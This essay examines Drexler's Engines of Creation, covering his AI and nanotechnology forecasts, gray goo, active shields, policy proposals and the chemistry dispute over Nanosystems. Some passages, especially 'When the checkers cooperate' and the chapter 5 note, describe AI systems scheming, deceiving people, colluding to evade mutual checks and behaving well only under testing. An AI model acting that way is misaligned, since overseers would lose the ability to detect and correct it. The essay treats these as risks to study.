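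Engineers also spend time waiting. Suppose that 1 per cent of an engineer's year, about 28 hours, goes on tests that faster thinking cannot shorten. The machine would then need 28 hours and ten seconds to do the year's work, and its speed advantage would fall from a millionfold to about a hundredfold. Drexler anticipated this objection. He replied that assemblers would build things so precisely that calculation could replace many tests, and that molecular machines could do the remaining experiments at high speed, a million at a time if necessary. This is a strong answer if he was right about assemblers. Without them most of the waiting remains, so his forecast for AI depended on his forecast for nanotechnology.

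Drexler expected progress to continue beyond a single machine mind. John McCarthy had pointed out that if engineers could fit one mind into a metal skull, they could fit ten thousand cooperating minds into a building. Drexler added that a large power station could run all of them at ten thousand times human speed, which by his figures would take a total of 1.5 gigawatts.

### Machines that build better machines

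Together, these steps form a forecast of accelerating change. Computer-aided design speeds up human engineers, and later automated systems overtake them. Meanwhile, partly with the help of those systems, engineers develop assemblers, which they use to build AI hardware a million times faster than a brain. Technology then advances rapidly until many fields reach the limits set by natural law, where Drexler expected progress to stop on a "lofty plateau".

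In chapter 11, Drexler added that AI systems able to build better AI systems would allow "an explosion of capability with effects hard to anticipate". This is very close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but Drexler does not cite Good in either chapter or their notes, so the resemblance doesn't establish that he got the idea from Good. He may have picked it up in conversation, or worked it out for himself from what he had already written about automated design.

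Good and Drexler also differ on what drives the acceleration. In Good's account, machines improve because each one is better at designing the next. Drexler attributes most of the acceleration to hardware, because better design leads to assemblers and assemblers lead to faster computers. He gives AI that improves AI a single sentence, in a passage about how governments might gain military power, and his argument does not depend on it.

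### The dangers he named

The genie machine has technical and social ability, so it can understand what people want and work out how to make it. It also controls energy, materials and assemblers. Drexler wrote: "What you ask for, it will produce." Today a person who wants something large has to persuade suppliers, workers and officials, any of whom may point out that it is a bad idea. A person with a genie machine would not need any of them. Drexler said little more about the danger, whereas Minsky had explained in 1984 how such wishes could go wrong.

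More broadly, Drexler feared that machines might replace people. He compared AI with gray goo because both would have abilities that evolution never gave to living things. AI systems that worked together as people do could out-think whole societies. Since knowledge brings power and power brings more knowledge, such systems might gather enough of both to displace us, "depending on their natures and their goals". He thought this would not be progress, since machines could outcompete us without being better in any other way. He concluded that people had to find ways to make thinking machines into "law-abiding citizens".

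The comparison with evolution is only partly apt. Natural selection favours organisms that spread, so living things behave as if they wanted to. Engineers choose what a machine tries to do, at least at first, and it need not compete with anyone. In a note to chapter 5, Drexler came closest to explaining why it might compete anyway. He wrote that a machine that passed the Turing test would have to plan and set goals as a human does, so it would be able to "plot and scheme" and might persuade people to make it more capable and better informed. It would also have to understand people and be able to deceive them, and it might or might not have firm ethical standards. This is the book's most modern passage on AI, but many readers probably never saw the note.

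Drexler wrote at greater length about what governments could do with obedient machines. AI that understood speech could listen to everyone, so a police state would no longer need half the population to spy on the other half. More importantly, states have always needed workers, which has given even harsh rulers a reason to keep their subjects alive. With assemblers and advanced AI to replace workers, engineers, administrators and even leaders, a state could discard anyone, or in principle everyone. Drexler thought that a democracy in that position would simply stop needing people as taxpayers and bureaucrats, which might be welcome, but that a totalitarian state might kill them. His argument holds even if the machines have no goals of their own, so it is harder to dismiss than the argument about displacement.

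He also feared that technical AI could give one side a sudden and massive military lead. In earlier arms races a country could fall several years behind and still defend itself, but he wrote that a lag of a single day in advanced AI or fast replicators could be fatal. He still opposed a halt to research, as he had in his 1985 talk. He wrote that only an immensely powerful world state could enforce a ban on AI everywhere, and he found that remedy terrifying.

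### Redundancy, diversity and the society of mind

If people could not stop AI, they would need AI they could trust. Drexler treated this as the engineering problem of building a reliable machine from unreliable parts. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables, he wrote, the bridge would probably last about ten years, and with ten cables, more than ten million years. A reader of the web edition later pointed out that if the ten-cable bridge falls only when six cables break on the same day, it should last about 30 billion years, so Drexler had understated his case.

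But the calculation assumes that the cables fail independently. If a storm strong enough to snap all of them comes once in a thousand years, the bridge will last about a thousand years however many cables it has. Drexler acknowledged that a dozen spare parts are no use if they share a fatal design error. He proposed varying the designs. For reliable transport between two islands, he suggested building two different kinds of bridge, then adding a tunnel, a ferry and airports. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had applied the idea to software by asking several programmers to solve the same problem separately and having their programs vote on the answer.

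Different designers can still make the same mistake. In 1986, the year *Engines* came out, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests. Multiple versions failed together on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Diversity still helps, but less than Drexler's bridge example suggests.

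Drexler applied redundancy to AI using Minsky's theory that the mind is a society of simpler parts. He expected advanced AI to have the same structure, with some parts making shaky guesses and others throwing out most of the bad ones. Parts that rejected a proposed action on ethical grounds would amount to a conscience. Designers could duplicate and vary the parts, and the machine would have more time for second thoughts because it would think a million times faster than a person. Drexler concluded that AI systems could be trustworthy, "at least by human standards".

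Minsky undoubtedly influenced Drexler here. Drexler describes Minsky's theory in chapter 5 and cites *The Society of Mind* again in the notes to this part of chapter 11. In the *True Names* afterword, Minsky had treated conflict within a mind as dangerous, because an owner with conflicting wishes cannot tell a machine what he really wants. Drexler instead used the theory to argue that such conflict could make a mind safer, because one part can correct another. They can both be right, since a conscience made of many well-designed parts would catch many errors, but somebody would still have to decide what it should object to.

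Drexler found a second model at the AI laboratory that Minsky had helped to start. Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981), in *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, had argued that science succeeds because many people with different views work on problems at once, and they developed a version of the programming language Ether to imitate some of this. Drexler took up their division of scientists into proposers, supporters and critics. More proposers produce more good ideas, and more critics catch more bad ones, whether they are people, programs or parts of a single mind. He extended the principle to government, where constitutional checks and balances do a similar job. He wrote, "When we build intelligent machines, we will use them to check and balance one ..."

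### The Agora

Drexler's most concrete proposal was for a system with no single mind in charge. With Mark Miller, a software engineer, he was developing what they called an Agora, after the Greek word for a meeting place and market. An Agora would consist of many independent programs, most of them simple and specialised, that sell services to one another. One might suggest a change to a design and another might analyse it. Drexler thought that such a system could produce extraordinary designs without any part of it resembling a person. Many people would write the programs, which would run on many machines, so any one group would find the system hard to seize and abuse.

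Drexler related the proposal to *Open Systems*, another memo from the MIT laboratory, by Carl Hewitt and Peter de Jong. They expected computing to depend on communication between subsystems that different people had built separately, often with different goals. Hewitt and de Jong saw this as a problem designers would have to deal with, but Drexler also saw it as an opportunity because he wanted independent parts.

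Drexler and Miller worked out the details after the book appeared. *Markets and Computation*, one of the papers they published in 1988, describes a market inside computers in which programs pay for processor time and storage and pass the cost on to whoever uses their services. The end user pays for everything, so programs that people find useful earn money and spread. The system's rules can make theft impossible, where human laws can only punish it afterward, because no program could read or alter another's contents without its consent.

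The market was partly an answer to EURISKO's parasites. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared several evolving systems by asking which kind of strategy, once common, no other could displace. Their answer was "self-rewarding" for EURISKO, because its heuristics helped rate one another, and "productive and wary" for a market. A program in a market can't award itself a high score, because its income comes from customers who can go elsewhere. Miller and Drexler called many of these points initial hypotheses that somebody would have to test by running such a system and inviting outsiders to compete in it.

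But customers can make mistakes, and a program might earn more by seeming useful than by being useful, especially if it understood its customers better than they understood it. The ban on theft also applies only inside the system, so a program could get around it by persuading an operator to change the rules. The Agora suits the simple specialists Drexler had in mind much better than it suits the scheming social AI of his note. Decades later, he returned to the idea of many specialised systems in work on AI risk that EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* lists as Comprehensive AI Services.

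### When the checkers cooperate

Machines can check one another only if they do not collude. Drexler warned that AI systems working together could out-think whole societies. If systems meant to report on each other agreed to keep quiet, people would have little chance of noticing. Varied designs offer some protection, since systems with different goals have less reason to collude. But different kinds of AI might still share an interest in having more computing power or less human supervision, just as rival firms share an interest in high prices.

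Research that Drexler knew makes this worry more serious. In the notes to chapter 2 he recommended *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had held tournaments in which computer programs played a repeated game. In each round, two programs choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets five and the other gets nothing. A program always scores more in a single round by defecting, but TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both tournaments. When Miller and Drexler ran their own simulation, cheats flourished while there were trusting players to exploit, and then TIT FOR TAT drove them to extinction.

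They took this as a sign that markets could encourage honest dealing between programs. But the game has no bystanders, and selfish players who meet repeatedly can also learn to cooperate at somebody else's expense. AI systems that checked each other's work every day could learn to do the same.

In *Engines*, Drexler argued only by analogy that AI systems could control other AI systems, since institutions such as courts already restrain other institutions. But courts work among people of roughly equal ability, and citizens can usually follow what the courts are doing. People could not follow an argument between machines that think a million times faster than they do, and would have to rely on other machines to explain it.

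Drexler's other safeguard was testing. He thought engineers could arrive at good designs without being good designers, as long as they tested patiently and kept what worked. This is sensible advice for a cable or a circuit, which behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but it is less helpful for a machine that can understand and deceive people. Such a machine might behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

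In a note to chapter 11, Drexler wrote that people could be safe without making every AI system trustworthy, as long as some were trustworthy and helped plan precautions against the others. This made the standard for his remedy much easier to meet, and it would limit the damage from a conspiracy that did not include every machine. People would still need a way to tell which machines to believe, and Drexler did not say how they would do it.

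## What the book said about replicators and how to survive them

Drexler could not see how people would survive replicators without help from AI, so much of his plan depended on AI that people could trust. He began the argument in chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation* by estimating how fast a system of assemblers could copy itself.

### The doubling calculation

Drexler allowed a million atoms for each assembler arm and about a hundred million for a simple computer. With a tape reader and equipment for processing chemicals, he estimated the whole replicator at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. Fast enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, so he thought the replicator could place a million atoms a second. At that rate it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes.

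A single machine working alone would make thirty-six copies in ten hours. But if every copy also makes copies, the number doubles every thousand seconds. Ten hours contain 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion. Drexler wrote that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, and that in another four hours they would outweigh the Sun and all the planets. (Five hours would be closer, because the Sun is about 330,000 times as heavy as the Earth, a difference of just over eighteen doublings.)

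Drexler immediately added that this could not happen, because the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then. The calculation gives the speed of growth only while every machine has the materials, energy and room it needs. In a factory vat, growth stops when the supplies run out. Outdoors, a replicator would have to find and break down its own food, and machines in the middle of a dense mass would soon run out. How far they spread would depend largely on how many kinds of food they could use.

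### Gray goo

Drexler thought engineers could make replicators that ate almost anything. All living things depend on DNA, RNA and ribosomes, and he believed evolution could not replace them. The first transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because they had better parts, and he expected early replicators to beat the best modern organisms for the same reason. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and cover the land with foliage that nothing could eat. Artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days.

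Drexler wrote that people who knew about nanotechnology called this the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was a reminder that something can win an evolutionary competition and still be worthless, or at least "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". He added in a note that gray goo might replace us and then be unable to evolve into anything interesting.

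He also compared replicators with nuclear weapons. Devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of special hardware and rare isotopes, but destroying all life with replicators would take "only a single speck made of ordinary elements". A speck would be enough because the number of replicators keeps doubling. Starting with a million instead of one would save only twenty doublings, or about five and a half hours.

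But the claim holds only for a replicator that can feed itself and survive almost anywhere, which no species of bacteria has managed in more than three billion years. The comparison with transistors isn't enough to support the claim, because a transistor computer did the same job as a vacuum-tube computer in the same kind of room. A replicator in the wild would have to digest wood, leaves and insects, each with different chemistry, while coping with the weather and anything that attacked it. Better parts would help, but somebody would still have to design a machine that could do all of this.

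The fear was older than the book. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* names the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the first scientists to voice it, in a 1972 lecture. Dyson predicted in the lecture that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the following century.

Drexler said it would be easy to make replicators harmless and stable. He thought it would be much harder to stop people from stealing and abusing them, because that would be "a game played against intelligent opponents". A second lock makes an accident less likely, but a thief or a hostile government will look for a way around it. Most people who have heard of gray goo think of it as a laboratory accident, an impression Drexler encouraged when he wrote earlier in the same chapter that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

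### Containing the first assemblers

Drexler used the term "leading force" for whichever organisation or alliance first developed assemblers. He expected a government or group of governments to control it. He asked readers to imagine themselves as well-meaning people who could set its policy.

The leading force could keep its replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Drexler preferred to build replicators that could not multiply unchecked even if they escaped. A counter could stop each one after a fixed number of copies. Designers could also make replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin" or on conditions found only in the laboratory. To keep them from evolving, designers could give each one several copies of its instructions to compare and a way to repair any differences. Most computer programs fail when changed at random, so he expected a mutant replicator to break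 down rather than improve.

All this protects people only from replicators whose makers want them to be safe. To discourage others from making their own, Drexler proposed that the leading force give away limited assemblers. These would build only what their makers had programmed them to build, and nobody could reprogram them without special tools that only assemblers could make. People could have cheap houses, cars and toothbrushes, so they would have less reason to steal or develop an unrestricted assembler. Drexler also thought this would ease the moral pressure to release unrestricted assemblers too early, since most of the benefits would already be available.

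Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely. For them, Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer and lets out information but no objects. The user moves a simulated assembler arm on a screen with a joystick, and a real arm inside the device makes the same movements with real molecules. The workspace is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. It is surrounded by layers of sensors and a diamond shell, with a small charge that burns everything inside if anyone tries to break in. These protective layers are about a million times as large as the workspace.

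Sealed laboratories would let hobbyists, and even children, experiment with dangerous replicators in what Drexler called complete safety. If somebody invented a useful product, the public could review it before anyone programmed limited assemblers to make it. The weakness is that a dangerous object would stay in the laboratory, but its inventor would leave knowing how to make another. Drexler admitted in a note that people might use the laboratories to develop machines that make assemblers, including machines that someone could build without already having an assembler.

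The leading force could also try to hide how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler expected the early protein machines to become obsolete quickly, so destroying the records of their design would slow imitators without slowing the leading force. Each team would know only its own part, as in the Moon programme, so nobody would need to forget anything. In a note he suggested locking the records away instead, because they would be historic. He said this would only buy time. Others would eventually work out the methods, and he called the policing needed to stop them forever "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

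### Active shields

If dangerous replicators were going to exist eventually, people would need a defence that worked outside the laboratory. Drexler thought a wall might stop small replicators but not a large, organised attack. He proposed an active shield, an automated defence that finds and destroys dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy germs.

To develop a shield, Drexler wanted to repeat on a much larger scale what Lenat had done with EURISKO's fleets. Engineers, hackers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would build attackers and defenders and set them against each other inside sealed laboratories. The leading force could then test the most promising shields in Earthlike environments in space.

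Drexler gave two reasons to think that a shield was possible. Living things have survived a billion years of attacks by viruses and bacteria, using molecular machines to fight molecular machines. Defenders also have general advantages, because they know the ground, can prepare positions and supplies, and have more allies nearby. He conceded that natural defences have often failed, but this matters more than he allowed. A species can survive even if its members' immune systems often fail, because the survivors have children. A shield against a replicator that could consume the whole living world could not be allowed to fail even once.

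A shield might also attack the wrong things, as an immune system does in an autoimmune disease. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised this objection in 2000. Drexler's answer in the book would presumably have been more testing, but a test in space could not include everything that lives on Earth.

Drexler himself stated the central difficulty, which is that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Worse, engineers would need assemblers to build the shield, and once they had them, dangerous replicators would already be possible. He expected a period of danger even with good planning.

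Drexler proposed giving the defenders a head start. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, they could do a million years of engineering in one year. A leading force that had such systems before anyone else might learn enough about what physics allows to build a shield against every possible replicator.

This moved the problem from nanotechnology to AI. Faster design helps attackers as much as defenders, so the plan works only as long as no one but the leading force has the fast machines. Drexler assumed it would keep its lead. If the outcome of an arms race were in doubt, he expected the leading force to use its strength to stop opponents from catching up. It would also have to trust designs that no human engineer had time to check, made by the kind of AI he thought might displace humanity. And a million years of engineering would not help if some attacks have no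 defence. Readers of the book were still arguing about whether such attacks exist in 1997 and 1998.

### The strategies of chapter 12

In chapter 12, Drexler gave his full case against halting research, rejecting each way of doing it. An individual researcher could refuse to do dangerous work, but others would do it instead. A campaign for a local or national ban could succeed only where governments listened to campaigners, so it would hand the lead to more repressive states. He thought this would be worse than giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally. Nuclear weapons cannot occupy a country, so its people could still resist an invader, but a state with assemblers and advanced AI could rule or exterminate even people determined to resist.

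Drexler thought a worldwide treaty was more promising, but he saw two obstacles. Treaties can define nuclear weapons by the rare isotopes they need, whereas biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way. Each step would bring medical or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no obvious place to set a limit. Inspectors would also have trouble finding violations, since replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. He worried that even a hacker in a basement might be close to a breakthrough.

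The basement was a poor guess about where AI would be developed. The most capable systems have come from companies with huge data centres, which inspectors could find, although anyone who obtains a finished program can copy and hide it. Drexler's point about the lack of a clear line has held up better, because it is still difficult to say which improvement to a useful program makes it dangerous.

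Drexler also considered suppressing the research by force. One power would have to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals and then watch every laboratory in the world forever. It would also have to give up its own research, after showing it was willing to conquer the world to get its way.

Drexler thought racing ahead in secret was no better, because too many people would have to work on the project for too long, and if Soviet leaders learned of it, they might attack while they still could. He also didn't expect a stable balance of power, since a single day's lead might decide a war. He took joint development with the Soviet Union more seriously. The two countries had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s, and verifying an arms control treaty would require nearly as much access to each other's laboratories as working together. But equal strength would not make either side safe. He compared the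 two countries to gunmen with their weapons drawn, each able to remove the threat by shooting first.

Drexler instead proposed combining parts of several of these strategies. The democracies would keep a lead large enough to let them be careful, because a leading force that feared losing might panic. They would use the time to build active shields and do as little as possible to frighten their opponents. The institutions in charge would work openly where they could, and would invite Soviet participation even if they expected a refusal. Drexler also wanted activists to guide research without trying to halt it, using "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until defences were ready.

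Drexler's model of an unthreatening defence was a missile shield in space that fired only at a mass launch, whichever side had launched it. No general would command it from day to day, so neither side could use it to attack. The other side would have to believe this, and Drexler explained in a note how inspections might persuade it. He distinguished between knowing what a device cannot do, what it can do, what it is, and how to make it. Inspectors could therefore check that a shield was useless as a weapon without learning how to build one.

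This reassurance is hard to reconcile with the leading force described in chapter 11. A government that learned its rival might soon stop it from ever catching up would have good reason to strike first, whatever its inspectors reported about the shield. Drexler thought opponents would see no advantage in attacking if the democracies were strong and did not threaten any government's control of its own territory. But the opponents would have to believe a promise about how the democracies would use a power nobody had ever held.

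Freitas and Merkle made a shorter version of the case against bans in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They argued that attempts to block research would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defence. The second claim is true of a ban on all nanotechnology, but it is much weaker against a ban on one dangerous kind of machine, which would not affect most defensive work.

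### How much warning gray goo would give

Freitas had proposed such a narrow ban four years earlier, in response to the renewed debate over dangerous technologies. His *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) was the first systematic estimate of how gray goo would behave. "Ecophagy" was his word for eating the environment. He concluded that replicators able to do this would take long and deliberate effort to design, and were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

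He also found that their heat would make them detectable. Rearranging chemical bonds produces waste heat, which Freitas put at about 100 million joules per kilogram of machinery. If the replicators worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, they would need about twenty months to convert all living matter. A rough check gives the same answer. The Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting it all would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Over twenty months, that adds between 5 and 6 per cent to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 1.4 per cent, or about 4 °C, to radiate the extra heat.

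Faster replicators would run hotter, so satellites would detect them sooner. Replicators slow enough to escape thermal detection would need many years, and inspectors could look for them by sampling soil, water and air. This changes Drexler's picture of a world reduced to dust in days. But early warning helps only people who have a defence ready, and the estimate depends on how wasteful the machines are. Drexler had calculated that careful design might in theory cut the waste a thousandfold, which would shorten the time in proportion. Freitas answered that nobody knew how to design a system that efficient.

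Freitas therefore recommended satellite monitoring, a long-term programme of research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. He exempted computer simulations. The moratorium avoids one of Drexler's objections to a treaty, because a machine that feeds itself in the wild is much easier to define than nanotechnology, but it does not help inspectors find a secret laboratory.

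Freitas thanked ten people for comments on drafts, including Merkle, Chris Phoenix and Eliezer Yudkowsky. So by 2000 Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, was also helping to check the technical case about gray goo. The paper soon reached the email list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology. In a message to the list titled *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for "hard numbers" in a debate that had too often stayed general, but also had a number of concerns about the analysis.

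### Manufacturing without replicators

Drexler had begun to revise his account by 1990, when he added a second afterword to the book. He now thought engineers had little reason to build anything that could survive in nature. A car needs petrol, oil and brake fluid, and no accident could make it run on tree sap. A replicator designed for a vat of special chemicals would likewise fail outside it. He wrote that the enormous problem that remained was "not one of accidents, but of abuse". He had also come to favour an early start on development, because work that began with cruder tools would go more slowly and leave more time for public debate.

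*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Drexler and Phoenix in the journal *Nanotechnology*, went further. The book had described replicators breeding by the ton in vats before they switched to making products. The paper instead proposed a desktop factory, with specialised machines fixed in place and conveyors carrying parts between them. Such a factory could make the parts for a second one, so production could still grow quickly, but neither factory could move about or find its own raw materials. Drexler and Phoenix argued that this would be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating machines.

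If they were right that desktop factories were more efficient, industry would lose nothing from a ban on free-living replicators. Drexler still held that gray goo was physically possible, though not with the tools of the time, and the efficiency argument would not deter somebody who wanted a weapon.

News reports made the change sound larger than it was. In *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, Rincon (2004) reported for BBC News that Drexler had backed away from his famous claim and admitted he had underestimated its impact. Drexler told *Nature* the same year, "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'." He thought the term had frightened people away from research unrelated to replicators.

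In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the gray goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" but insisted that advanced nanotechnology still raised serious concerns. He complained that an Australian newspaper had quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, reported his warning about its use in powerful weapons that do not replicate. By then, he wanted people to pay more attention to competition between states, which he had treated in 1986 as a danger alongside gray goo.

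## Drexler's doctorate under Minsky and the dispute over its science

The dangers Drexler described depended on whether anybody could build an assembler. In 1986 he argued that it was possible, mainly by analogy with living cells. Over the next six years he tried to support the claim with calculations, in a doctoral thesis that Minsky supervised and in *Nanosystems* (1992), the textbook that grew out of the same work. Minsky's backing helped him get a doctorate and an audience, but most chemists remained unconvinced.

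### The study group and the degree

The MIT Nanotechnology Study Group gave Drexler an early audience, but few of its members could check his chemistry. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990), who had studied chemistry among other subjects at MIT, recalled the group from his student days. He wrote that its members were computer scientists, not chemists or physicists. They handed out drawings of gears, bearings and memory circuits made of atoms, and assumed that if these designs failed, others would work. They wanted to discuss how such machines would affect medicine, industry and warfare, and what would happen if an army of them got out of control.

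A group that Minsky advised was discussing runaway machines in the 1980s. Garfinkel does not mention Minsky, and it is unclear how often Minsky attended. The MIT Nanotechnology Study Group's newsletter printed the programme for a two-day symposium in January 1990 (*MIT NSG IAP program*, 1990), which included talks on the rotary motors of bacteria, protein design, privacy and life extension. Drexler gave the opening lectures. Minsky was not a speaker, though he could have helped the group in other ways.

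By then Drexler had been in California for several years. According to *Kim Eric Drexler*, an encyclopedia entry, he was a visiting scholar at Stanford from 1986 to 1991 and taught the first formal course in nanotechnology there in the spring of 1988. His notes for the course grew into *Nanosystems*, and early versions of some chapters became his thesis. He therefore did much of the work across the country from Minsky, his supervisor.

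MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve Drexler's plan of study, so he took the degree through the Media Lab, where Minsky was a professor. Because the lab's programme in Media Arts and Sciences belonged to the School of Architecture and Planning, MIT's catalogue files his thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), under architecture. The catalogue lists Minsky as the only adviser and does not name the other committee members.

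Minsky made this route possible but probably contributed little to the technical content. Drexler's designs for mechanical computers were already public in 1990, when Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to chemists. In *Virtual Molecular Reality* (1995), Minsky joked that he had signed Drexler's thesis, but that Drexler would not have signed a thesis by Minsky on the subject.

### What the calculations showed

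According to its abstract, Drexler's thesis aimed to assemble the tools for analysing machines with moving parts a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and then to apply them to computing and manufacturing. The sixteen chapters of *Nanosystems* run from the physics of heat and friction, through bearings, gears and computers, to ways of getting started. None of the chapters is about artificial intelligence or the dangers of replicators, and nothing in them shows that Drexler inherited Minsky's worries about thinking machines.

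One of the main problems was heat, which keeps every atom moving. A robot arm of molecular size would tremble, and if its tip strayed by about the length of a chemical bond, it could put atoms in the wrong place. Drexler's proposed arm is about 100 nm long and 35 nm thick, and contains about four million atoms. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives its stiffness as 25 newtons per metre. An arm like this behaves like a spring, and the typical size of its tremble is

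x = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness. At body temperature, kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing by 25 and taking the square root gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.013 nm. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nm long, so the arm would typically be off by less than a tenth of a bond.

But an arm that works a million times a second has many chances to make a rare large error. Suppose that a step fails whenever the tip is more than r = 0.1 nm to one side of its target. The chance of failure is then e^(−r²/2x²), or about one in five trillion, so the arm would fail roughly once every two months. An arm a tenth as stiff would fail about one step in twenty.

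This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similar materials, and why the shape of each part matters so much. Freitas gives the thermal movement of a diamond-like rod 10 nm long as about 0.01 nm if it is 1 nm wide, but about 0.1 nm if it is 0.3 nm wide.

The calculation is a good answer to the objection that heat alone rules out such machines. It does not settle whether an atom brought to the right place will form the right bond, which was the main thing chemists doubted. It also assumes an arm of stiff, diamond-like material, which nobody knew how to make.

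Drexler designed a one-kilogram manufacturing system that would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour and give off 1.1 kilowatts of heat. Small machines would make tiny blocks, and larger machines would join these into bigger and bigger blocks, an arrangement known as convergent assembly. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond. Doing it in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms, but each would weigh only about 10⁻¹⁹ kilograms, so together they would weigh less than two grams, not counting bases, power supply and controls.

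Jacob Rintamaki, who hopes to run experiments of this kind himself, went through the book's headline figures one at a time in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). He concluded that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turned out slower or weaker. He remained sceptical about the one-hour figure, because nobody is close to building such a system and friction among its many parts might waste far more energy than Drexler allowed.

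Drexler also designed computers without electronics. In his rod logic, thin rods slide in channels, and a knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it pass, representing a 0 or a 1. A logic gate would take up about 10 cubic nanometres. Rintamaki's rough model of a gate on a 2024 chip is a cube 24 nm on a side, which has over a thousand times the volume. The rod gate would switch in about a tenth of a nanosecond, slower than a modern transistor. Drexler chose rods partly because their behaviour is easier to calculate than that of electrons on this scale. He wanted to show that computers at least this good were possible, without claiming that rods were the best way to build them. Later studies found sources of friction that he had missed, and in 2018 Ralph Merkle, Freitas and others published a design that uses only links and rotary joints.

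### Arguing from physics without a prototype

Drexler called this way of working exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. He asked what known physics allows people to build, even if nobody yet has the tools to build it. His model was the British Interplanetary Society, whose members worked out in the 1930s that rockets could carry people to the Moon. An engineer using this method allows wide margins for error and avoids any design that depends on unsettled science, even if that means rejecting some machines that might have worked, in order to avoid accepting any that would not.

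In the book's last chapter, Drexler outlined a route to the finished factory by reasoning backward from it to simpler machines, then to machines that work in liquid, and finally to things chemists could attempt with proteins or the new microscopes. But this is a list of stages, and the case for the finished factory doesn't depend on it.

James Nowick, who was finishing a doctorate in chemistry at MIT, told Garfinkel that chemists could not simply publish a prediction of how something would work. "You really have to have scientific results," he said. Drexler replied that engineers routinely discuss projects before starting them. Both described their own professions accurately, but engineers usually plan with parts that already exist, and Drexler had no such parts.

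Garfinkel made a more serious complaint about the method. If a chemist showed that one of Drexler's molecules would fall apart, Drexler could propose a different arrangement of atoms, and nobody could prove that every arrangement would fail. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that Drexler was wrong. However many designs failed, one working machine would still prove him right. Because his claim was so hard to disprove, his critics' failure to refute it was much weaker evidence in its favor than he sometimes suggested.

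The debate produced one real test of Drexler's chemistry. Rick Danheiser, a professor of chemistry at MIT, said that Drexler's rod logic included structures that "can't possibly exist", because they contained an unstable type of four-sided carbon ring. Drexler answered that a similar ring is unstable mainly because it reacts with others of its kind, which it does even at 25 degrees above absolute zero. The rings can meet in a flask, but a machine would hold each one in place, away from the others. He telephoned Danheiser, who by Drexler's account agreed. Chemists' instincts about molecules in solution could therefore mislead them about molecules in a machine. His argument also relied heavily on keeping stray molecules out of the machine.

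Robert Silby, another MIT chemist, objected that molecules vibrate and bend, while Drexler "bangs them and they go." The arm calculation largely answers this. Garfinkel's objections were harder to answer. He argued that a single atom would stick to the arm, and that pulling it off might take more energy than the machine had. He also doubted that one arm could handle every kind of molecular fragment, since a protein usually handles only one or two. Drexler replied that arms would use a set of specialised tools with standard handles, and that other machines would load the tools in advance. Garfinkel thought this merely restated the question of how a few tools could make so many products.

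### What attracted Minsky

Minsky had fewer doubts, and in *Virtual Molecular Reality* he explained why the subject appealed to him. As a child he built a Tinkertoy tower that reached the top of a hotel lobby. Construction toys, he said, teach children that a few kinds of parts can make endless different structures, as a few kinds of atoms do in chemistry and a few axioms do in mathematics. Tinkertoy parts also fit together exactly, whereas every piece he cut from wood came out at least a sixteenth of an inch wrong because he forgot the width of the saw, and the errors added up. Two molecules of the same kind are identical, so molecular parts would fit as well as Tinkertoys.

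Minsky had also tried to make small machines himself. In college, he and two friends imagined a workshop that would build another a tenth of its size, which would build a smaller one in turn, reaching the scale of atoms after about eighty years. In 1955 he developed a device that could write letters less than a thousandth of a millimetre high. He had therefore been interested in the subject long before he knew Drexler, and his support was not just a favour to a student.

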